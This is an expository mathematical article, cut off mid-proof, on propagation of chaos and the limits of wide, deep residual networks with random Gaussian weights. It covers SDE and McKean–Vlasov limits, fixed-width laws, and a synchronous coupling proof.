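# Propagation of chaos and the infinite-width limit of neural networks with shared random weights

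## What is a wide random network, and what does it mean to take its width to infinity?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence coded as numbers, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Before training, the weights are random. The coordinates of the vector are called neurons, and a large network has thousands in each layer.

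Propagation of chaos is a property of large systems of interacting random particles. As the system grows, any fixed number of the particles become independent, with a common law (probability distribution), and remain so over time even though every particle keeps interacting with all the others. The idea comes from the kinetic theory of gases. In a wide network with random weights, the neurons can be treated as the particles and the layers as time. The random path of one typical neuron then represents the thousands of paths in the actual network.

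### A residual network with random weights

The standard example is a residual network, in which each layer adds a scaled update to the vector instead of replacing it. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, study the following version, for an input $a$ with $d$ coordinates:

$$Y_0 = W_{\text{in}}\,a, \qquad Y_l = Y_{l-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\, W_l\, \varphi(Y_{l-1}), \quad l = 1, \dots, L.$$

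The vector $Y_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. It has $n$ coordinates, one per neuron, and $n$ is the width of the network. The number of layers, $L$, is its depth. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately. Hayou and Yang use the ReLU, $\varphi(x) = \max(x, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each layer has a fresh $n \times n$ matrix $W_l$, whose entries are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. The entries of $W_{\text{in}}$ have variance $1/d$. (Some residual networks have an inner layer inside each block. There the size of the inner layer is the block width $M$, and the size of the hidden state is the embedding dimension $D$.)

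The variance $1/n$ is what makes a limit in the width possible. Coordinate $i$ of the product $W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})$ is the sum $\sum_j W_l^{ij}\varphi(Y_{l-1}^j)$. With $Y_{l-1}$ fixed, this is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance

$$s_l^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \varphi(Y_{l-1}^j)^2 .$$

Different rows of $W_l$ have no entries in common, so the updates of different neurons are independent given $Y_{l-1}$. They also have the same variance. Every neuron receives input from all the others, but the neurons interact only through the average $s_l^2$.

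The factor $1/\sqrt{L}$ similarly controls the scale as depth grows. It gives each of the $L$ updates a variance of order $1/L$, so their sum is of order 1. If the factor is instead $L^{-\alpha}$, the hidden states blow up with increasing depth when $\alpha < 1/2$, and the total contribution of the updates tends to zero when $\alpha > 1/2$.

### The law of large numbers, and where it stops

By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from a distribution approaches the distribution's mean as the number of draws grows. The share of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin has mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 for 100 tosses and 0.005 for 10,000.

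The same thing happens in the first layer of the network. If we scale the input so that $\|a\|^2 = d$, the coordinates of $Y_0$ are exactly independent standard Gaussians, and $s_1^2$ is an average of $n$ independent terms, each with mean 1/2 and variance 5/4. Its standard deviation is about $1.12/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.11 at width 100 and 0.011 at width 10,000. In a very wide network, replacing $s_1^2$ with 1/2 therefore causes very little error.

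This argument no longer applies after the first layer, because all the coordinates of $Y_1$ depend on the same random number $s_1^2$. They are therefore not independent, and $s_2^2$ is an average of dependent terms. The dependence is weak, since the squares of two different coordinates of $W_1\varphi(Y_0)$ have covariance equal to the variance of $s_1^2$, which is $5/(4n)$. But each new layer adds to the dependence, and propagation of chaos is needed to rule out that it builds up until the averages no longer converge.

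If the averages do settle at every layer, the variance is easy to compute. In the infinite-width limit, a neuron's distribution is symmetric around zero, so the ReLU keeps half of its mean square, and each layer multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/(2L)$. Hayou and Yang give the factor for the whole network as $(1 + 1/(2L))^L$. This is 1.61 for 5 layers and 1.64 for 50, and it approaches $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ as $L$ grows.

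### Limits of random objects

Taking the width to infinity means comparing a sequence of networks of growing width, each with its own draw of the weights. As the width grows, the law of a fixed number of hidden-state coordinates can converge, and so can the histogram of all the coordinates. The hidden states themselves cannot converge in any ordinary sense, because networks of different widths have hidden states in different spaces.

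A sequence of random variables $X_n$ converges in law to $Z$ if the probability that $X_n \le x$ approaches the probability that $Z \le x$, at every $x$ where the latter has no jump. The values of $X_n$ themselves need not converge. For example, let $X_n$ be the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin, minus $n/2$, divided by $\sqrt{n}/2$. Then $X_n$ converges in law to a standard Gaussian, but its value keeps fluctuating as the tosses continue.

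The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two laws are. It is the smallest possible average gap between two random variables constructed together, one with each law (a common variant uses the root of the average squared gap). For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.1, the best construction shifts the first variable by 0.1 to get the second, so the distance is 0.1. Any other construction still gives an upper bound on the distance, and the usual proof of propagation of chaos gets such a bound by running the finite system and its limit with the same noise.

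Two more objects come in once the layers become a continuous time. Brownian motion is a continuous random path $B_t$ that starts at 0 and whose increments over separate stretches of time are independent, each Gaussian with variance equal to the length of the stretch. A walk that takes $L$ steps of $\pm 1/\sqrt{L}$ per unit of time looks more and more like it as $L$ grows. A stochastic differential equation (SDE),

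$$dX_t = b(X_t)\,dt + \sigma(X_t)\,dB_t,$$

describes a path that over a short time $h$ moves by about $b(X_t)h$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma(X_t)^2 h$. In the example $dX_t = -X_t\,dt + dB_t$, the drift pulls the path back towards zero while the noise kicks it away, and in the long run $X_t$ has a Gaussian law with variance 1/2. If layer $l$ corresponds to time $t = l/L$, each layer lasts $1/L$, and its update has variance $s_l^2/L$, which is just the form that the noise term takes.

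### Chaos, from gases to diffusions

A system of $n$ random particles is exchangeable if shuffling their labels leaves their joint law unchanged. The neurons of the network are exchangeable. To relabel them one permutes the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and both the rows and columns of every $W_l$, and a matrix of independent, identically distributed entries has the same law after such a permutation. The empirical measure of the particles puts mass $1/n$ on the value of each:

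$$\mu^n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_{X^i}.$$

The empirical measure of the neurons records how their values are distributed, but not which neuron has which value. The variance $s_l^2$ is an average under this measure, so each neuron depends on the others only through it.

Chaintron and Diez (2022), in *Propagation of chaos*, trace the central notion to Boltzmann, who derived the equation for a dilute gas in the nineteenth century under the assumption that two molecules picked at random are nearly independent. This was molecular chaos, an assumption that physicists fought over for decades. Mark Kac turned it into mathematics in 1956. In Kac's definition, exchangeable particles are chaotic with limit law $\mu$ if, for every fixed $k$ and all bounded continuous functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$,

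$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_1(X^1)\cdots f_k(X^k)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; \prod_{i=1}^k \int f_i\,d\mu \qquad (n \to \infty).$$

Chaos propagates if a system that is chaotic at time 0 is still chaotic at every later time $t$, with some law $\mu_t$. In a stronger, pathwise version, the entire trajectories of the $k$ particles become independent. In a network, a trajectory is the sequence of a neuron's values in all layers.

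Kac proved the property for a toy gas in which each particle has a one-dimensional velocity. At random times, a random pair collides, and their velocities $v, w$ become $v\cos\theta + w\sin\theta$ and $-v\sin\theta + w\cos\theta$ for a random angle $\theta$. Collisions preserve the sum of the squared velocities, so if this sum is initially $n$, the system stays on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$. The proof, outlined in *Random many-particle systems* (2011), uses a series for the evolution that converges on a short time interval. The length of this interval has a uniform lower bound, so the argument can be repeated to reach any finite time.

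The equilibrium of Kac's gas, the uniform law on the sphere, illustrates what the definition requires. The $n$ velocities are never independent, since any $n-1$ of them determine the last one up to its sign. But as $n \to \infty$, any fixed number $k$ of them approach independent standard Gaussians. This is enough for chaos, which concerns only groups of fixed size and allows the full set of velocities to remain dependent.

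In 1966 Henry McKean extended the idea to particles that diffuse, each with its own independent Brownian motion $B^i$:

$$dX_t^i = b(X_t^i, \mu_t^n)\,dt + \sigma(X_t^i, \mu_t^n)\,dB_t^i .$$

Here the particles interact only through their empirical measure $\mu^n_t$. As $n$ grows, each particle approaches a solution of the McKean–Vlasov equation, which has the same form but with $\mu^n_t$ replaced by the law of the solution itself, $\mu_t = \text{Law}(X_t)$. A residual network with one input is close to such a system, with no drift and with noise whose strength depends only on the empirical measure.

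Alain-Sol Sznitman's lecture course at Saint-Flour, published in 1991, gave the theory its standard form. It contains an equivalence that later work uses constantly. In the version given in the second part of Chaintron and Diez's *Propagation of chaos* (2021), three conditions are equivalent for exchangeable particles: chaos with limit law $\mu$, convergence of the law of just two particles to $\mu \otimes \mu$, and convergence in law of the random empirical measure to the deterministic measure $\mu$.

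The proof is short enough to give. For a bounded continuous $f$, write $m = \int f\,d\mu$. Expanding the square and using exchangeability,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f(X^i) - m\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}[f(X^1)^2] + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathbb{E}[f(X^1)f(X^2)] - 2m\,\mathbb{E}[f(X^1)] + m^2 .$$

If two particles become independent, each with law $\mu$, the right-hand side tends to $0 + m^2 - 2m^2 + m^2 = 0$, and the empirical average converges to $m$. Conversely, picking $k$ distinct particles at random from a large system is almost the same as drawing $k$ times, with replacement, from the empirical measure, with an error at most of order $k^2/n$. If the empirical measure is close to the fixed law $\mu$, the $k$ particles are therefore nearly independent draws from $\mu$. *On Kac's Chaos And Related Problems* (2012) makes the equivalence quantitative, so that a rate of convergence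 in one formulation gives a rate in the others, though not always the same one.

For the residual network above, Hayou and Yang prove that any two neurons become independent as width and depth both go to infinity. To check this by simulation, they drew 10,000 networks of width and depth 500, picked three neurons of the last layer and plotted the joint distribution of each pair, which matched a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The equivalence justifies looking at pairs. However, the plots could hardly have shown the remaining dependence, because it should be of order $1/n$, or 0.002, and 10,000 samples determine a correlation only to within about 0.01.

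### Chaos among trained parameters

Hayou and Yang's theorem covers a network before training, and its particles are the values that the neurons hold for a given input. In the first results on chaos in neural networks, each particle was the small vector of parameters belonging to one hidden neuron, and time counted the steps of training. Three groups studied networks with one hidden layer this way in 2018 (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos). In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019) proved that the empirical measure of the trained parameters converges to the deterministic solution of a partial differential equation, and that the parameters of different neurons become independent. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the histograms of trained parameters were nearly identical for 10,000, 100,000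 and 250,000 neurons. In *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020) added a rate for a continuous-time model of training: with the small steps of the earlier papers, the mean squared gap between a neuron's parameters and their limit is of order one over the number of neurons. With steps that do not shrink as the network widens, they found a limit that keeps some noise, a McKean–Vlasov diffusion. In *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019) showed that the trained weights do not become independent in networks with three or more hidden layers, so they had to take whole paths of weights from input to output as the basic units. More recently, *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) gives estimates for residual networks in training, and *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos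 in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds that hold for all training times.

### When the limiting law is itself random

An empirical measure can also converge to something random. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with a 30% or a 70% chance of heads, and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable, but the share of heads converges to 0.3 or 0.7 rather than to their average, 0.5. Any two tosses have covariance 0.04, however many tosses there are, because both depend on which coin was picked.

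By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence consists of independent draws from a law that is first chosen at random. Finite exchangeable sequences need not have this form. For example, two cards dealt from a deck of one red and one black are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws has the same joint distribution. *Chaoticity for multi-class systems and exchangeability within classes* (2007) restates the corresponding result for growing finite systems, that the particles converge in law to an infinite exchangeable system exactly when their empirical measures converge to the random law of de Finetti's theorem. Chaos is the special case in which this law is not random.

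For a bounded continuous function $f$, the covariance of $f(X^1)$ and $f(X^2)$ tends to the variance of $\int f\,d\mu$, where the limit $\mu$ is now random. The correlation that remains between two particles therefore measures how random the limit is. If the variance $s_l^2$ in a residual network kept fluctuating at infinite width, the neurons would share a random variance and would be independent only conditional on its value. This weaker property is called conditional propagation of chaos. It typically appears when a common noise drives all the particles and so does not average out as their number grows.

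### Three ways to share a matrix

A network uses each weight matrix only once if it processes a single input, runs only a forward pass and has a fresh matrix in every layer. Practical networks use their matrices many times, and there are three kinds of reuse, with different consequences.

One draw of the weights serves every input. Send two inputs $a$ and $b$ through the same network, and neuron $i$ receives two updates built from the same row of $W_l$. Given the previous hidden states, these are jointly Gaussian with covariance

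$$\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \varphi\big(Y_{l-1}^j(a)\big)\,\varphi\big(Y_{l-1}^j(b)\big).$$

Different rows are still independent, so we can treat the pair $(Y^i(a), Y^i(b))$ as the particle and look for chaos among the neurons as before. The two values in each pair stay dependent at any width. So do a neuron's values at different tokens of a text, the word pieces that a language model processes side by side. If we treat the tokens rather than the neurons as the particles, the weights become common noise.

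Training requires the gradient, the derivative of the network's error with respect to its weights. The chain rule computes it in a backward pass, from the last layer to the first, by multiplying with the transposes $W_l^\top$ of the matrices used in the forward pass, so hidden states and gradients depend on the same Gaussian numbers. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) studies the first forward and the first backward pass, before any weight has changed. It finds that the coordinates of both become independent in the limit of infinite width, and that each pass has its own limiting recursion.

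In the third case every layer uses the same matrix, $W_l = W$ for all $l$, as in recurrent networks. The first step of the calculation above then fails because the hidden state $Y_1$ already depends on $W$. Fixing $Y_1$ therefore changes the distribution of the entries of $W$, and $W\varphi(Y_1)$ is no longer a vector of independent Gaussian variables with variance $s_2^2$.

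## How does one layer after another become a stochastic differential equation?

At a fixed width $n$, a residual network with Gaussian weights already moves in the same way as a standard numerical scheme for an SDE. Given $Y_{l-1}$, the coordinates of $W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})$ are independent Gaussians with variance $s_l^2 = \|\varphi(Y_{l-1})\|^2/n$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. We can therefore write

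$$Y_l = Y_{l-1} + \frac{\|\varphi(Y_{l-1})\|}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\xi_l}{\sqrt L},$$

where $\xi_l$ is a vector of $n$ independent standard Gaussians. The law of $\xi_l$ is the same whatever the value of $Y_{l-1}$, so $\xi_l$ is independent of all earlier layers.

The vectors $\xi_l/\sqrt L$ have exactly the law of the increments of $n$ independent Brownian motions over successive stretches of length $1/L$. If we put $B_{l/L} - B_{(l-1)/L}$ in their place, the network becomes the Euler scheme for

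$$dX_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\|\varphi(X_t)\|\,dB_t, \qquad X_0 = W_{\text{in}}\,a.$$

An Euler scheme approximates an SDE by holding its coefficients constant during each short step. Here each step is a layer, and the coefficient is the volatility, the factor in front of $dB_t$. The network differs from the SDE only in updating its volatility once per layer instead of continuously. The updates are Gaussian from the start, so the argument doesn't require a central limit theorem.

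The error is easy to estimate if $\varphi$ is Lipschitz, meaning that $|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)| \le C|x-y|$ for some constant $C$. (For the ReLU, $C = 1$.) During one layer $X$ moves by an amount of order $L^{-1/2}$, so the frozen volatility is wrong by the same order. This error multiplies a Brownian increment of variance $1/L$, which gives a mean squared error of order $L^{-2}$ per layer. Errors from different layers are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to order $L^{-1}$ over $L$ layers. Early errors also distort the later volatility, but over a fixed time this only multiplies the total by a constant. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (Marion, Fermanian and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding bound, $\mathbb{E}\|X_{l/L} - Y_l\| \le c/\sqrt L$, at fixed width.

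Written out for neuron $i$, the equation is

$$dX_t^i = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \varphi(X_t^j)^2\Big)^{1/2} dB_t^i .$$

Each neuron has its own Brownian motion, and the neurons affect each other only through their shared volatility, so a few neurons with large positive values make every neuron noisier. As the width grows, the neurons approach independent solutions of a limiting equation. The $n$ Brownian motions are enough for only one input, because the joint equation for two inputs needs a matrix of noise.

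### The first diffusion limit

Peluchetti and Favaro (2019), in *Infinitely deep neural networks as diffusion processes*, were the first to obtain a limit of this kind. They wanted to fix a problem with very deep random networks. In a tanh network with 500 layers of 500 neurons and no residual connections, the input had no visible effect on the output. They made the random weights smaller for deeper networks, so that the total randomness stays bounded as depth grows.

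Their residual block has a second activation function $\rho$ outside the matrix product:

$$Y_l = Y_{l-1} + \rho\big(W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1}) + b_l\big).$$

In the simplest case, the entries of $W_l$ are independent with variance $\sigma_w^2/(nL)$, and those of the bias vector $b_l$ with variance $\sigma_b^2/L$. The argument of $\rho$ becomes small as $L$ grows, so only the behaviour of $\rho$ near zero matters. If $\rho(0)=0$, then $\rho(u) \approx \rho'(0)u + \tfrac12\rho''(0)u^2$. The linear term gives the noise. The quadratic term has a positive or negative mean of order $1/L$ in every layer, and these means add up to a drift. With $v(x) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\|\varphi(x)\|^2/n$, the limit is

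$$dX_t^i = \rho'(0)\sqrt{v(X_t)}\,dB_t^i + \tfrac12\rho''(0)\,v(X_t)\,dt .$$

If $\rho$ is the identity, $\sigma_w = 1$ and there are no biases, this reduces to the equation above. Peluchetti and Favaro assume that $\varphi$ is twice differentiable, which excludes the ReLU, but the bound of Marion and colleagues covers it. For $\rho = \tanh$, the drift vanishes because $\rho''(0)=0$. The swish function $x/(1+e^{-x})$ has $\rho'(0)=\rho''(0)=1/2$, which gives a drift of $v/4$. When $\varphi$ is the identity, this drift grows with the square of the hidden state. The theory does not rule out paths that reach infinity in finite time, although none appeared in 10,000 simulated networks.

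To check the limit for tanh, Peluchetti and Favaro drew 10,000 networks with 500 layers and width 500, applied each to the inputs 0 and 1, and compared the first output coordinate with draws from the SDE. The distributions agreed well. But they simulated the SDE with an Euler scheme, which also takes discrete steps, so the comparison mainly tests the approximation of tanh near zero and hardly tests the error from discrete layers.

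### How large should each update be?

The SDE explains why $\alpha = 1/2$ is the critical exponent for updates scaled by $L^{-\alpha}$. For general $\alpha$ the network is an Euler scheme with steps of length $L^{-2\alpha}$, and after $L$ steps it reaches time

$$T = L \cdot L^{-2\alpha} = L^{1-2\alpha}.$$

Only $\alpha = 1/2$ keeps this time fixed. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 layers, the SDE runs only until $T = 0.001$, and the output nearly equals the first hidden state. With $\alpha = 1/4$, it runs until $T \approx 32$, long enough for exponential growth to dominate.

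Marion and colleagues turn this into bounds for a class of networks in which the mean squared length of $\varphi(Y)$, or of whatever vector takes its place in the block, lies between half and all of $\|Y\|^2$. The class includes blocks of the form $V_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_lY_{l-1})$. Because the outer matrix is independent of the past and has mean zero, the cross terms between updates vanish on average and their squared lengths add up. This gives

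$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{2L^{2\alpha}}\Big)^L - 1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|Y_L-Y_0\|^2}{\|Y_0\|^2} \;\le\; \Big(1+\frac{1}{L^{2\alpha}}\Big)^L - 1 .$$

At 1,000 layers, the middle quantity is at most 0.001 for $\alpha = 1$, between 0.65 and 1.72 for $\alpha = 1/2$, and more than 6 million for $\alpha = 1/4$.

A mean can be large because of a few extreme networks, so Marion and colleagues also prove that the relative change $\|Y_L-Y_0\|/\|Y_0\|$ tends to zero in probability for $\alpha > 1/2$ and to infinity for $\alpha < 1/2$. The second result requires a width of at least 9. At $\alpha = 1/2$, they simulated 10,000 networks of width 100 with 1,000 layers, and the middle half of the ratios $\|Y_L\|/\|Y_0\|$ lay between 1.21 and 1.34. Gradients have the same threshold. They pass through the network almost unchanged above 1/2, and their mean squared change explodes below it.

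These results conflict with a common view of residual networks as discretised ordinary differential equations (ODEs), in which each layer adds an update of size $1/L$. With independent weights of mean zero, $L$ such updates mostly cancel, and their sum is only of order $1/\sqrt L$. The weights also do not approach a function of depth that could appear in an ODE. Rescaled independent weights approach white noise, as *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) points out, and only their running sum has a limit.

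The factor $1/L$ gives a non-trivial ODE if the updates do not cancel. This happens, for instance, when the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. If $W_l = \mathcal{W}(l/L)$ for a bounded Lipschitz function $\mathcal{W}$, then neighbouring layers push the hidden state in nearly the same direction, and the limit is

$$\frac{dX_t}{dt} = \mathcal{W}(t)\,\varphi(X_t),$$

with an error of order $1/L$. The function $\mathcal W$ may itself be random. Marion and colleagues give the example of matrix entries that follow independent Gaussian processes with covariance $\exp(-(s-t)^2/(2\ell^2))$ between depths $s$ and $t$.

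Sharing a single matrix across all layers is an extreme case of smoothness. *Neural signature kernels as infinite-width-depth-limits of controlled ResNets* (Muça Cirone, Lemercier and Salvi, 2023) studies networks that read a time series step by step. If the network draws fresh weights at each step, with variance inversely proportional to the step length, the limit at fixed width is an SDE. If it draws the weights once and reuses them at every step, with variance independent of the step length, the limit is a differential equation whose coefficients are random but constant in time.

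Even independent weights of mean zero can give an ODE if the activation comes after the matrix. Each coordinate of $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_lY_{l-1})$ then has a positive mean, about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its argument. With the factor $1/L$, these means add up to a finite drift and the noise disappears. With the factor $1/\sqrt L$, they would add up to order $\sqrt L$, and Peluchetti and Favaro note that the drift then blows up.

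There is a continuous range between independent and smooth weights. In further simulations, with width 40 and 1,000 layers, Marion and colleagues used as weights the increments of fractional Brownian motion, a Gaussian process with a parameter $H$ between 0 and 1. The increments are independent for $H=1/2$ and positively correlated for larger $H$. A sum of $L$ increments of unit variance has size $L^H$, which suggests a threshold at $\alpha = H$. The simulations showed this threshold for $H$ between 1/2 and 1, but for smaller $H$ the threshold stayed at 1/2.

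Training can change the regime because it creates dependence between the layers. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) found in numerical experiments that trained weights could lead to an ODE, an SDE or neither, depending on factors such as the smoothness of the activation function.

### The laws at fixed width

Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, examines the solutions of the SDE when the width stays fixed. The main tool is Itô's lemma, the chain rule for SDEs. If $dX_t = \sigma_t\,dB_t$ in one dimension and $g$ is smooth, then

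$$dg(X_t) = g'(X_t)\,dX_t + \tfrac12 g''(X_t)\,\sigma_t^2\,dt .$$

The second term appears because the square of a Brownian increment over a time $h$ has mean $h$, so the sum of these squares over a fixed time does not vanish as the steps become finer.

For a ReLU network of width one, the equation is $dX_t = \varphi(X_t)\,dB_t$. If $X_0 \le 0$, the volatility is zero and the neuron never moves. If $X_0 > 0$, then $dX_t = X_t\,dB_t$, and Itô's lemma with $g = \log$ gives

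$$X_t = X_0 \exp\big(B_t - t/2\big).$$

This process is called geometric Brownian motion. The logarithm of $X_t$ is Gaussian, so $X_t$ is log-normal. At $t = 1$ its median has fallen to $0.61\,X_0$, its mean is still $X_0$, and its mean square has risen to $2.7\,X_0^2$, because most networks shrink the value while a few enlarge it greatly. Hayou simulated 5,000 networks at each of three depths and found that the log-normal distribution fit closely at 50 and 100 layers but poorly at 5.

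A different activation function gives a completely different law. Hayou takes $\varphi(y) = \exp\big(h^{-1}(y)^2\big)$, where $h(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{u^2}du$. By Itô's lemma, $Z_t = h^{-1}(X_t)$ then satisfies

$$dZ_t = -\frac{\pi}{4} Z_t\,dt + \frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\,dB_t ,$$

which is the equation $dX_t = -X_t\,dt + dB_t$ run at $\pi/4$ times the speed. For a given start, $Z_t$ is Gaussian, but the hidden state $X_t = h(Z_t)$ has such heavy tails that its variance at $t=1$ is infinite. The log-normal law, by contrast, has finite moments of every order.

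For larger widths there is usually no closed formula for the hidden state, but the length of the activation vector is still tractable for the ReLU. Let $K_t$ be the number of active neurons, those with a positive value. Each of them adds $\|\varphi(X_t)\|^2/n$ per unit of time to the squared length on average, and taking the logarithm brings in a negative correction from Itô's lemma. The result is

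$$\log\frac{\|\varphi(X_t)\|}{\|\varphi(X_0)\|} = \frac{\hat B_t}{\sqrt n} + \frac1n\int_0^t\Big(\frac{K_s}{2} - 1\Big)ds ,$$

where $\hat B$ is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. The first term is Gaussian and the second varies only with the number of active neurons, so the length is approximately log-normal. Hayou compared this with 5,000 simulated networks of depth 100 at each of the widths 2, 3, 4, 6, 20 and 100. A Gaussian curve fitted the logarithm well even at the smallest widths, for which there is no rigorous explanation. A possible reason is that the integral averages out changes in $K_s$.

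The same formula leads to a curious change between widths 3 and 4. If half of the neurons are active on average, and we leave out networks that start with none, the mean of the logarithm grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{4(1-2^{-n})} - \frac1n .$$

This is $-0.50$ at width 1, $-0.17$ at width 2, $-0.05$ at width 3 and $+0.02$ at width 4, and it approaches $1/4$ as the width grows. Hayou states the rate for all depths, but for $n \ge 2$ it is exact only at $t=0$. After that, the ReLU makes the distribution of a neuron asymmetric, because positive values raise the volatility and negative ones do not, and the share of active neurons need not remain one half. The growth at width 4 is also too small to see in the 30 paths that Hayou plots for each width. The logarithm varies between networks with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average of 30 paths has a standard error near 0.09, several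 times the predicted growth of 0.02.

If every coordinate of a ReLU network's hidden state is zero or negative, $\varphi$ returns the zero vector, and no later layer changes the state. The $n$ starting values are independent and symmetric, so the network starts this way with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a thousand at width 10. Hayou proves that in the infinite-depth limit, a network that does not start in such a state almost surely never enters one. The length cannot reach zero because the right-hand side of the formula for its logarithm is finite at every finite time.

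At finite depth, a single large Gaussian step can still switch off all the neurons. In a network of width one that starts with a positive value, this happens only if a standard Gaussian falls below $-\sqrt L$ in some layer. The probability is about 6% for 5 layers and less than $10^{-10}$ for 50. In Hayou's simulations, again with 5,000 samples, networks with all neurons off also become rarer as either depth or width increases.

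### Why depth alone does not give a universal law

The last hidden state is the sum of the first one and $L$ small Gaussian updates, so one might expect it to be Gaussian when $L$ is large. But the size of each update depends on the earlier ones, and the usual central limit theorem does not apply. In the SDE, the sum becomes the integral

$$X_1^i = X_0^i + \int_0^1 \frac{\|\varphi(X_t)\|}{\sqrt n}\,dB_t^i .$$

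Such an integral is Gaussian when the volatility is a fixed function of time. At finite width the volatility is random and depends on the same Brownian motions that drive the neurons. The activation function determines this dependence, which is why the width-one examples have such different laws.

Greater width reduces this randomness by averaging over more neurons. For the ReLU at width $n$, the Brownian term in the logarithm of the volatility has standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$ at $t=1$, which is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Once the volatility is a deterministic function of depth, each neuron has a Gaussian distribution, and the activation function affects only its variance.

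## Why can each neuron be replaced by an independent solution of a limiting equation?

At infinite depth and fixed width, all neurons share one volatility, the square root of the average of $\varphi(X_t^j)^2$ over the neurons. If the neurons were independent with a common law, this average would approach an expectation as the width grows, and each neuron would follow the McKean–Vlasov equation

$$d\tilde X_t = \big(\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\tilde X_t)^2\big)^{1/2}\,dB_t, \qquad \tilde X_0 \sim \mathcal N\big(0, \|a\|^2/d\big).$$

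No other neuron appears in this equation. However, the argument assumes the independence that we want to prove. We therefore solve the limiting equation first, then show that the neurons of a wide network stay close to independent copies of the solution.

Solving the equation looks circular too, since the volatility depends on the law of $\tilde X_t$ and the law depends on the volatility. But an expectation is not random, so the volatility is some fixed function of time. The solution is then a Gaussian starting value plus independent Gaussian increments, which makes it Gaussian with mean zero for every activation function. Only its variance $v(t)$ is unknown, and it solves an ordinary differential equation,

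$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\,\varphi\big(\sqrt{v}\,Z\big)^2, \qquad v(0) = \frac{\|a\|^2}{d},$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. If $\varphi$ is Lipschitz and the input is not zero, this has exactly one solution. For $\varphi = \tanh$, for example, the right-hand side is always below 1, so the variance grows by less than 1 over the whole network.

The shortcut works because the volatility does not depend on the neuron's own value. The standard existence proof, which *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* applies to this equation, also covers cases without the shortcut. The proof starts from any candidate law for the path, computes the volatility from that law, solves the resulting SDE and takes the law of the solution as the next candidate. For two candidates, the squared distance between the new laws at time $t$ is at most a constant $C$ times the integral of the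 old squared distance up to $t$. After $k$ rounds, the bound on the squared distance contains the factor $(Ct)^k/k!$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows, so the candidates converge to a single law.

### The coupling proof

We couple each neuron $i$ of the finite network synchronously to its own copy $\tilde X^i$ of the limiting process, with the same starting value $X_0^i = (W_{\text{in}}a)^i$ and the same Brownian motion $B^i$. The copies are independent because the starting values and Brownian motions of different neurons are independent and the volatility is deterministic. Each copy depends strongly on its own neuron, which keeps the two close.

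The proof compares three volatilities: that of the network, that of the limit, and an intermediate one computed from the independent copies,

$$S_t = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{j}\varphi(X_t^j)^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \sigma_t = \big(\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\tilde X_t)^2\big)^{1/2}, \qquad \tilde S_t = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{j}\varphi(\tilde X_t^j)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Subtracting the limiting equation from the equation of neuron $i$ cancels the starting values and leaves

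$$X_t^i - \tilde X_t^i = \int_0^t (S_s - \sigma_s)\,dB_s^i .$$

Let $\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}|X_t^i - \tilde X_t^i|^2$, which is the same for every $i$ because the neurons are exchangeable. The mean square of an integral against Brownian motion is the time integral of the integrand's mean square (the Itô isometry). Together with $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$, this gives

$$\Delta_t = \int_0^t \mathbb{E}(S_s-\sigma_s)^2\,ds \;\le\; 2\int_0^t \mathbb{E}(S_s-\tilde S_s)^2\,ds + 2\int_0^t \mathbb{E}(\tilde S_s-\sigma_s)^2\,ds .$$

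The integral of $(S_s-\tilde S_s)^2$ is the stability term. It measures how much the volatility changes because the neurons have already moved away from their copies. Both volatilities are lengths of vectors divided by $\sqrt n$, and the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference. If $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, then

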